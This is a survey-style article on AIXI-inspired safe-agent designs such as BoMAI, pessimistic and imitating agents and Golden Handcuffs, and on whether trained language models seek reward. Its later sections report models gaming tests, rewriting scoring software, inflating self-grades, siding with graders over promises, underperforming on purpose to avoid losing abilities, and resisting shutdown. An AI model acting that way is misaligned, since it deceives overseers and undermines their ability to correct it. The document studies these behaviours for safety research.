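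This theorem rests on the Space Requirements Assumption, that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory during an episode than the true one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in a public leaderboard of programs for simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median and compared its width with the number of variables describing the task. The networks were 8 to 20 units wide for tasks with two or three variables, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for two tasks with 24. The number of variables can't explain the fourfold difference between those last two, since it is the same for both. The comparisons also didn't test one system that contains another, which is what the assumption concerns. Cohen and colleagues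 don't claim to have settled the matter.

They can offer only informal reasons to expect the agent to be safe in the short run. It should learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. It could also try to blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside, but they reply that it could cause such damage only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by doing nothing.

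A more ordinary problem is that the agent is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not its answers are right. The operator could use the next episode to ask for the strongest argument against the previous answer. Another version puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. These remedies may take several attempts to get right, which is acceptable only if the failures stay harmless.

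Cohen also offered prizes for criticism. The largest award Cohen listed in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* was $120, which went to Wei Dai for pointing out that a model containing simulated aliens who predict accurately may have a short description. This is close to Christiano's worry about the universal prior. The memory penalty doesn't obviously remove the problem, since such a model could do much of its computing between episodes.

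### Planning for the worst plausible case

BoMAI's safety depends on walls. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can act in the open. It ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose value is highest in the worst of the models it has kept:

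$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

Suppose the agent has three models and is considering a new plan:

| World-model | Probability | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new plan works well | 80% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The new plan works fairly well | 16% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The new plan ends all reward | 4% | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary reward maximiser expects a reward of about 0.83 from the new plan and takes it. A pessimist with β = 0.95 also takes it, because it assigns 96% probability to the first two models combined, and the lower of their two predictions is 0.7. With β = 0.97, the pessimist must also consider the third model, so it stays with the familiar plan.

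A pessimistic agent would rarely discover anything on its own, so a mentor explores for it. At each step the agent picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring tends to zero.

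Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that a program can recognise, within set limits on time and memory, from the history and the next action. For every such event, the agent's models include a punishing twin of the true world, which behaves identically until *E* happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. No observation can count against the twin before *E* happens. If the twin is among the models the agent keeps, any plan that causes *E* has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. With *w*(μ_E) for the twin's starting weight,

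$$P(\text{the agent is ever the first to cause }E)\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Nobody has to define *E* for the agent, or even think of it in advance. But if the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, reducing the risk to 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first would help, because both the true world and its twin would gain weight as other models failed.

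The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave like its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. The agent learns to favour heads, so an observer who suspects the coin is biased eventually becomes 99% sure of it. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. As the theorem requires, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly avoid making the choice that first takes the observer past 99%, but the mentor then makes it instead. So the agent can create a situation in which an ordinary action by a trustworthy mentor has a result that the mentor alone would rarely have produced.

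### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

An agent without a reward has no incentive to tamper with one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. It keeps a set of the most probable models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

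If one model assigns a 70% probability to the demonstrator going left and another assigns 50%, the lowest probabilities are 50% for left and 30% for right. The agent goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30% of the time and asks in the remaining 20%, but it stops asking once its models agree.

A parameter α determines how improbable a model may be and still count. With probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator, that model never leaves the set. For |*A*| possible actions, the probabilities θₜ of asking then satisfy

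$$\mathbf{E}\sum_t\theta_t^3\;\le\;|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\,(24/w+12)$$

The bound on the right side is finite, so the questions become rarer, but it can be very large. If the true model starts with a weight of 1/1,000, keeping it in the set with 99% probability requires an α of 1/100,000. With two actions, the bound is then about 5 × 10¹⁹.

A toy experiment went much better than this. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged 487 requests for help per run, or roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. But the set of models included the true one from the start, as in the theorems.

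Cohen and colleagues also prove that events the demonstrator would make very unlikely stay unlikely under the imitator. The protection is weak because the limit on an event's probability under the imitator falls only with a power of a logarithm. When the demonstrator's probability is minute, squaring it lowers the limit by a factor of only about eight. They give no general advice on choosing α, which depends on a weight that designers have to guess. An imitator also isn't meant to do better than the person it copies. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes using an imitator, instead of an ordinary predictive model, as the trusted policy that a reward maximiser must stay close to.

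### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler way to make a reward maximiser cautious. Their agent maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number that the designers choose. After a long run of rewards near 1, the agent believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose, like an employee in "golden handcuffs", who is paid too well to afford to leave.

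Take *L* = 99 and an agent that expects 0.9 from carrying on as before. It considers a new plan that is worth at most 1 if all goes well, but leads to −99 with probability *p*. (Values are on the same scale as single rewards.) The plan is then worth at most

$$(1-p)\times 1+p\times(-99)=1-100p$$

This is less than 0.9 whenever *p* is above 0.1%, so the agent refuses. If the worst reward it could imagine were 0, it might accept the same plan at any risk up to 10%.

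Refusing works only if a safer plan exists. When the agent's best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor. If all other outcomes are worth 1, this happens once the unavoidable risk of −*L* reaches 2/(*L* + 1):

| *L* | Risk above which the agent refuses the new plan | Unavoidable risk at which a mentor takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1% | 20% |
| 99 | 0.1% | 2% |
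| 999 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step *t* this happens with probability *t*^(−1/3), and the chosen mentor then acts for ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, mentors still act about a fifth of the time after a million steps and about 3% after a billion.

### How well the agent performs

The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. Call a step bad if, from the situation the agent is in, handing over to some mentor would be worth at least ε more than letting the agent continue. For any ε above 0, and leaving out mentors with a negligible chance of selection,

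$$\frac{\mathbf{E}\,[\text{number of bad steps among the first }T]}{T^{2/3+\varepsilon}}\;\to\;0$$

Since *T*^(2/3) grows more slowly than *T*, the share of bad steps approaches zero as *T* increases. At a million steps, *T*^(2/3) is 1% of *T*, and at a billion it is 0.1%. The pessimistic agent of 2020 had only one mentor and no such rate guarantee. As with Inq's guarantee, the comparison starts from the situation the agent has already reached.

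The bound also has large constants. The full bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls includes the term 6(*L* + 1)²*T*^(2/3), which is 60,000 × *T*^(2/3) when *L* = 99. Each shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed *T* even without the theorem. The bound is therefore uninformative until *T* passes about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. The agent may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

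If the agent's real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps on which it hands over for safety during its entire existence is also at most *L*/(1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the prior weight of the true environment. With *L* = 99, γ = 0.9 and a true environment whose program is 1,000 bits long, this limit is about 686,000 steps.

### Why new situations make the agent hand over

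An agent that has only ever seen good rewards still stays cautious because the universal prior includes programs that match all its experience so far and then behave differently. Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by its stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. The program "halt when the alarm first rings" is short, while picking out an unremarkable step usually takes a longer program, which may have to include the step's number.

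The proof combines two programs:

1. One simulates an ordinary world that fits the history so far.
2. The other watches the history and may halt. Once it does, every later reward is −*L*.
3. Until then, the combination predicts exactly what the ordinary world predicts, so no evidence can count against it.
4. If a short program halts at the present moment, the combination is only a little longer than the ordinary world's own program. The agent therefore has to take it seriously.

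Let *M*(*h*) be the probability that a program made of random bits halts exactly at history *h*, and let *c* be the length of the code that joins the two parts. The agent's best expected value then satisfies

$$V^*(h)\;\le\;1-(L+1)\,2^{-c}\,M(h)$$

so a large enough *M*(*h*) pushes the value down to −1 and a mentor takes over. The agent can't treat everything as new in this sense, because the values of *M* along any one history add up to less than 1. At most 99 moments in its whole existence can score 1% or more.

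The safety guarantee follows for any event *E* that some program can recognise from the history and the next action. If *K*(*E*) is the length of the shortest such program and

$$L\;\ge\;2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a fixed constant *C*, the agent will never cause *E* until a mentor has done so. An event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an *L* of at least a million, even if *C* is zero. For *L* = 99, *K*(*E*) and *C* together must come to less than 7 bits, which is far too few for almost any event that matters. Real protection needs a huge *L*, and the capability bound then becomes much weaker. With *L* at a million, it says nothing before about 10³⁸ steps.

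The agent's caution about *E* fades as mentors cause it repeatedly. If *L* is 1,000 times the required minimum, for example, the agent may cause *E* itself only after mentors have done so at least 36 times. This lets mentors show the agent that something unfamiliar is acceptable.

The dogmatic prior also uses the threat of punishment to hold an agent to familiar behaviour, but it makes the agent almost certain that the punishment would follow if it did anything else. Golden Handcuffs keeps the ordinary universal prior and makes the punishment much larger, so even a small probability of it is enough to deter the agent.

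### What the guarantees leave out

No computer can run any of these agents in their general form. The imitator becomes computable if its candidates are limited to programs that run quickly, and Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their pessimist. Both would still be far too slow with a realistic set of models. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could learn something similar, and say that only experiments can show whether designers can balance safety against performance.

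Every guarantee also assumes a good mentor. For Golden Handcuffs, the mentor only has to know something safe to do, which is easier than recognising every dangerous action. But it must know this in whatever situation the agent has created, and the coin example shows that even a sensible policy can have bad results when it takes over from another policy.

The guarantee about events covers only harm that is new and simple to describe. "The agent sends its first message outside the company" might qualify. "The agent gives subtly misleading advice" probably wouldn't, because it is hard to specify and may have happened many times before. Harm that the agent never observes is even harder to cover, because the program that recognises it would have to infer the consequences from the agent's actions. The agent also resists new events whether they are good or bad, so it may refuse to do something valuable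 that no mentor has managed to do.

Ebtekar and Cohen mention another gap, which is that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took over the original agent could be powerless to stop the successor.

### What the designs keep from AIXI

BoMAI, the pessimist and the Golden Handcuffs agent still explicitly maximise reward, but the imitator does not. BoMAI maximises reward only within the current episode. All four need their hypotheses to include the true environment, the true demonstrator or both.

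The broad priors of the pessimist and Golden Handcuffs satisfy realizability, and they also make the agents safe because they include worlds that turn terrible after an unprecedented event. Such odd hypotheses cause trouble elsewhere in AIXI's theory. An agent whose prior excluded them might learn faster, but it would lose this protection.

The proofs also assume that the agent's program is outside its environment. BoMAI's sealed room is meant to make this roughly true in practice, and BoMAI's safety theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. The largest obstacle to using any of the designs is still their need for unlimited computation.

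### AIXI Labs

AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit announced in 2026, aims to apply such ideas to agents built on language models. Its core team of Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar regards most AI research as either mathematically clean but narrow, or practical but too opaque for rigorous claims about safety. They want methods that are both general and provable. The team aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence would endanger humanity, which could support a pause in its development. It also aims to build prototype safeguards, largely inspired by Cohen's cautious agents, and persuade leading AI companies to adopt them.

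Some critics worry that a better theory of AIXI could help someone build a dangerous agent. The founders reply that engineers usually develop new capabilities before anyone can explain them, and that they would advise against training language models to be more like AIXI. Another critic points out that real systems have to decide in finite time, so the lab would have to study approximations as well as the ideal agent.

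A deeper objection is that AIXI solves the wrong problem. Developers use reward to bring about the behaviour they want, whereas AIXI's goal is the reward itself. On this view, companies train models on human text and then reward them over short episodes because people can judge short episodes fairly well, and they will move to longer ones only if the reward keeps working. The critic would rather start from an assistance game, in which an agent has to work out what a person wants and help to achieve it.

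The founders believe that agents that keep learning from reward over long periods will resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but they accept that this needs a more rigorous argument. Their case for studying reward maximisers depends heavily on this claim, while the deferring imitator depends on it much less because it has no reward to maximise.

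## Whether trained neural networks behave like reward maximisers

The founders of AIXI Labs expect agents that keep learning from reward to grow more like AIXI. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that there is no general reason to expect this. AIXI's formula makes it search for reward, but training uses reward only to strengthen some of a network's habits and weaken others, so the trained network may not value reward at all. If Turner is right, the arguments about wireheading hold for AIXI but may not apply to real systems. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that language models often cheat on tests and that some act on their beliefs about what a grader will score. It is much harder to find out whether any of them wants reward for its own sake.

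### Turner's objection

The difference is easiest to see in REINFORCE, a training rule from 1992 whose descendants developers still use on language models. Suppose a network with adjustable numbers θ takes action *a* in situation *s* and earns reward *r*. The rule then changes θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here α is a step size, *b* is the average reward so far, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes the same action more likely in the same situation. For example, a robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of rubbish or drive past it. It has one adjustable number for each choice, and its average reward is 0.5. If it picks up the rubbish and earns 1, then with α = 0.4 the chance that it does so next time rises from 50% to about 55%. If it earns less than 0.5, the chance falls.

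Reward determines only the size and direction of the change. Unlike AIXI, the robot's network doesn't need to calculate or represent reward.

Turner imagines that a person presses a button whenever such a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and that each press triggers an update. Training strengthens whatever led up to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Once the robot learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, since training has never strengthened any thoughts about doing so. If the robot cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to, because it would clear no rubbish while pressing the button. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which judges every change to itself by its present goals, reasons in the same way.

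Training selects networks that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this does not mean their goal will be reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it did not produce creatures whose goal is to pass on as many genes as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a particular object, and that object is the only red one around, training favours going to red objects just as strongly as it favours getting reward.

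Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the learner tries everything. A person who learned this way would have to cross the world to take a very rewarding drug. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would quickly kill itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter had proved something similar about exploration. Developers can also keep the reward button out of the agent's reach until it understands what the button does.

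Turner expects trained agents to have some weaker interest in reward, and he can't rule out agents for which it is a strong motive. In a 2023 note, he limits his analysis to REINFORCE and similar methods, which learn a policy without a model of the world, but he has since said he meant the lesson to apply more widely. He also quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI might take control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its goals. A network that does not value reward is therefore not necessarily safe.

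### Systems that plan for reward

In his essay, Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever unless its reward were something like a constant. He disputes only the claim that real training methods lead towards AIXI. He has also accepted that a system optimises for reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for reward, as AIXI's does.

People disagree about which real systems this includes. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, uses a network to estimate how good a position is and searches through possible moves. Turner thinks the whole system does not directly optimise reward, because its search relies on learned estimates, which may favour things that were previously associated with winning, such as capturing pieces. One critic replies that deeper search corrects the estimates, because once the search reaches the end of the game, the program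 uses the actual result and will give up pieces if that makes a win more likely.

The critic seems right about board games, but this has little to do with wireheading. AlphaZero's search covers only legal moves, so its plans for more reward are plans to win. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne exempt programs like this from their 2022 argument.

### How training could favour reward-seeking

In the discussion below Turner's essay, Paul Christiano says he expects that once a network understands its situation well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will earn more reward than "try to complete the task", so training will favour the first policy. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this depends on how often the two policies differ. If they differ only when the agent seizes its reward channel, an agent that never tries this may still have the task as its goal. But if people rate its answers, it can almost always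 get slightly higher ratings by working out what the raters will like.

Even a small advantage in reward compounds over training. In a simple model of selection, each strategy gains weight in proportion to its reward. If aiming at the task earns 0.90 on average and aiming at the rater earns 0.92, each round multiplies the odds of aiming at the rater by 0.92/0.90. Starting from odds of one to a thousand, the two strategies become equally likely after about 314 rounds. But if the network never aims at the rater, training cannot strengthen that strategy.

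Steven Byrnes, whose position lies between Turner's and Christiano's, argues that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Early in training, reward and success at the task usually coincide, so the agent may come to want either or both. If it first comes to want success at the task, and understands its own training well enough, it may avoid experiences that would teach it to want reward instead.

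Another reply is that developers are, in effect, the ones searching for reward, because they keep the training methods that raise it and drop those that don't. Turner thinks this selection pressure is probably too weak to make networks care about reward. It helps explain why networks become good at whatever developers measure, but networks could do so whether or not they want a high score.

### AIXI between two fields

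Cole Wyeth argues that AIXI stands between machine learning and agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal agents that MIRI pursued. Its theory is broad enough to describe a superintelligence, but it is about learning and search, which modern AI also uses.

Wyeth's main argument compares approaches to safety by how much they assume people can see or change inside an AI system. Some researchers hope to find a concept such as human values in a network's model of the world. Others study training in such fine detail that Wyeth thinks it is hard to know which result to aim for. AIXI's theory assumes a predictor whose inner workings nobody can read, and a planner that uses its predictions to pursue reward. Wyeth thinks this fits current systems fairly well, but he concedes that it may still assume too much, because reinforcement learning produces a policy without separate planning that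 people could inspect.

A commenter generally sympathetic to AIXI objected that the theory does not address inner alignment, the question of whether the goals a network forms during training are the ones its developers wanted. The question doesn't arise for AIXI because its goal is given by definition. Wyeth replied that AIXI can go wrong in a similar way. If its prior gives too much weight to a false theory of where reward comes from, AIXI may do very strange things for a long time while still trying to maximise reward. From outside, this would look much like having the wrong goal, but the cause is a mistaken belief that evidence could in principle correct, whereas a network with the wrong goal could have perfectly accurate beliefs.

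Wyeth also considers three ways a trained network might stop pursuing reward. It might change when training ends and people start to use it, it might change as it comes to understand itself better, or it might have learned a substitute that later stops matching reward. Wyeth has come to take the last two less seriously. Developers reward networks on a very wide range of tasks, and he suggests that a network able to handle new tasks should also keep pursuing reward in them.

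But an agent's skill can carry over to new situations when the intended goal does not. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right through a level instead of collecting the coin as intended. More varied training would break accidental correlations like the one between running right and reaching the coin. This supports Wyeth's case, since only reward itself always correlates with reward, but it also supports Turner's if the intended task correlates with reward almost as reliably.

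### Cheating on tests

An agent that exploits a flawed test is not necessarily altering the process that produces its reward, and neither behaviour proves that it wants reward for its own sake. Training could make cheating a habit the same way it teaches the robot to pick up rubbish.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several models, mainly OpenAI's o3, cheating on programming and research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where o3 could read the whole scoring program. On one task in the second set, it eventually cheated in every run. In some runs it returned an answer the scoring program had already worked out, which exploits a flawed test. In others it changed the scoring software so that any answer would pass, which alters the process that produces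 the score.

o3 seemed to know what it was doing. METR showed it one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding different instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
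|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help medical research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences mean little, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

METR points out that o3 received no reward in these tests. A high score changed nothing in the network, so METR concludes that o3 had learned to cheat during training and carried the habit over. AIXI's theory predicts that an agent will take control of its score if this brings reward, so it can explain o3's behaviour only if o3 thought a reward might follow. Turner's account does not require that belief. He has also said that cheating of this kind does not count against his essay, which was about what networks value.

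The problem continued in later models. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, so METR trusted neither figure. In the examples METR gives, the model exploited flaws in the tests, such as by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer, but this doesn't show what the model wanted.

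Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks that forbid some shortcuts, and all five attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and AISI concludes that the details of training matter a good deal. This doesn't fit the idea that capability alone turns a network into a reward maximiser.

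AISI set up one test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. A model working on it tried to access the systems that ran the evaluation, which set off a security alert. This went beyond exploiting a flawed question, but the model could equally have been looking for the answer or trying to control its score. Asking models about their motives doesn't resolve the question either. When AISI asked them about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

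### What networks learn from flawed rewards

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) ran the language-model experiment closest to the delusion box. They used REINFORCE to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news stories. In one condition, the models graded their own answers from 0 to 1, and the grade was their reward. In another, they still graded themselves, but their reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

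When Llama graded its own summaries and those grades set its reward, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was only about 0.05. Without self-grading, both were about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they set it. The models didn't always abandon the task, since Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while still inflating its grades.

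The experimenters gave these models control over their reward, so the models did not have to discover a way to tamper with it. Both AIXI's theory and Turner's account predict the result. Turner's account predicts it because REINFORCE makes high grades more likely whenever high reward follows them, whatever the network's goals are.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on programming tasks where cheating could earn reward. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. They had also taught some copies of the model a set of rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on programming tasks, even when the training kept rewarding them for following the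 rules. But on written tasks unlike those in training, they cheated less than the original model. This looks more like a habit tied to one kind of task than a general desire for reward.

Rewarding a behaviour isn't always enough to make it a habit, because the network has to try it first and then carry it over to other tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Using reinforcement learning to get models to cheat was harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss models do so much more readily.

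In June 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether language models would go from milder forms of gaming to tampering with their own reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported on reward hacking in training environments like those the company used for its products. Højmark and colleagues, summarising that study and related work, write that training on open reward hacking also increased misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations. Researchers can partly prevent this with prompts that narrow the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward.

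In these experiments, the models learned to exploit flawed tests, but they also behaved harmfully where there was no test to exploit. AIXI's theory does not predict this, because a reward maximiser misbehaves only when it expects to gain reward by doing so. A prompt could also reduce the harm while the same behaviour still earned the same reward, which suggests that part of the harm comes from what the network learns about breaking its instructions.

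### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested more directly whether models aim at whatever is scored. A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers separated the two as follows:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants.
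2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs and the leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can then finish only by breaking the promise.

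None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate an example. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, for early and late versions of o3 from a training run meant only to improve its abilities. These versions had not yet had any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
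|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers found a similar trend with documents about trivial programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their preferences among the others changed comparatively little.

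Teaching models to cheat strengthened the effect. On short programming tasks, the grader's supposed preference shifted the style of gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average. After other researchers had trained the model to reward hack, the shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The fictional documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, which suggests that the training had taught them more than those specific exploits.

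This supports Christiano's prediction better than any of the cheating on tests does. A network that had learned only to complete tasks would not break a promise 87% of the time under one belief about its grader and 9% of the time under another. This behaviour also comes close to meeting Turner's own definition of a reward optimiser, an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

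The experiment doesn't show why the models sought the grader's approval. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid retraining and pursue some other aim later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. None of their main tests gave the models a chance to take over the reward process, so the results don't show whether a model that seeks a grader's approval would also try to replace the grader.

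Some evidence also comes from networks' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from other tasks, and that this difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. At least part of the model's success in training therefore depended on processing information about the grader, which Turner's argument does not require a network to do.

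Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed o3's written reasoning through the same training run. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included none. It also wrote more about rewards, monitoring and hidden tests, even in one type of test where its reasoning stayed about the same length. In recent ChatGPT traffic, however, the researchers confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03% of the model's turns.

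Later training had mixed effects. In a scenario about falsifying records, reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had just stopped writing down its reasoning. When they ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3, they found none of the broader misalignment that Anthropic had reported. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during o3's training, which might explain the difference.

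### Shutdown and retraining

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish found that unfinished tasks lead some frontier models to resist shutdown. An agent that expects to lose reward if it stops would also resist, according to Ring and Orseau's argument about the survival agent. But the models may simply have a habit of finishing tasks, since training usually rewards finished work and may include few examples of stopping early. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling a model that it will get full marks if it allows the shutdown. A reward maximiser that believed this would stop resisting, while a model with a strong habit of finishing tasks might still resist.

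In one test of a different threat, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told o3 that if it scored above a certain level, its developers would not deploy it and might remove some of its abilities. The version from late in the original training misbehaved in 1.7% of test runs, mainly by giving wrong answers on purpose. The finished model misbehaved in 10.8%, and the consequences for its deployment or abilities seemed to be at least part of the reason.

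A model that was only trying to maximise its test score would have answered as well as it could, so those 10.8% of runs count against the simplest version of the reward-maximiser theory. They fit better with a model that was protecting its abilities or its future use, although it may instead have believed that a hidden grader would reward a low score. Its reasoning mentioned graders or oversight in more than half of all runs, so both explanations remain possible. The test didn't involve altering the reward process.

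### How far AIXI's assumptions apply

The wireheading argument requires a model that explicitly maximises reward. Training does not guarantee this, but it did make o3's choices depend more on what the model thought a grader would reward. The argument predicts cheating, tampering and attention to graders whenever these bring reward. It does not explain why results differ so much between model families, or why cheating in training can lead to unrelated harm.

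A network has no universal prior, so it has to learn about tampering from its training data or discover it by trial and error. This may partly explain why some models are hard to train to cheat. A network's lack of unlimited computation matters less, since even the small models in Africa and Ting's experiment learned to inflate their own rewards.

A network is also less separate from its environment than AIXI is. It may be able to alter the software that scores it, as the delusion-box argument requires, and each reward during training can change the network itself. The network could therefore seek reward to protect its other goals from retraining, a motive AIXI does not have.

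## Language models as approximate universal predictors

AIXI combines a predictor with a planner that uses the predictions to pursue reward. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks pursue reward, but the predictor has a closer counterpart in today's AI. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous and varied body of text. Several researchers, including Hutter, regard pretraining as a bounded approximation of Solomonoff's method. The comparison has large gaps, but it has led to a theorem about why a common restraint on reinforcement learning may fail, and similar ideas underlie a proposal for a powerful AI that only predicts.

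### Why next-token training resembles Bayesian inference

Pretraining scores a model by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. Suppose that each training sequence comes from one of many sources, and that source ν supplies a share *w* of the sequences. The predictor with the lowest average loss is then the Bayesian mixture of the sources:

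$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

For example, let half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. The best predictor gives heads a probability of 50% at first, 82% after one head and 89% after two, because each head makes it more likely that the sequence comes from the first coin. A network that has reached the lowest possible loss makes the same predictions. Its weights stay fixed while it reads a sequence, but its predictions change as if it were applying Bayes' rule. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) calls this amortised inference, since training does the heavy computation once, in advance.

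If the sources were all computable processes, with more weight on simpler ones, the ideal network would be Solomonoff's predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to get closer to this ideal by running programs on universal Turing machines to generate the training data. They had to limit the programs' length and running time. The idea was that developers could relax these limits as they enlarged the network and its training set.

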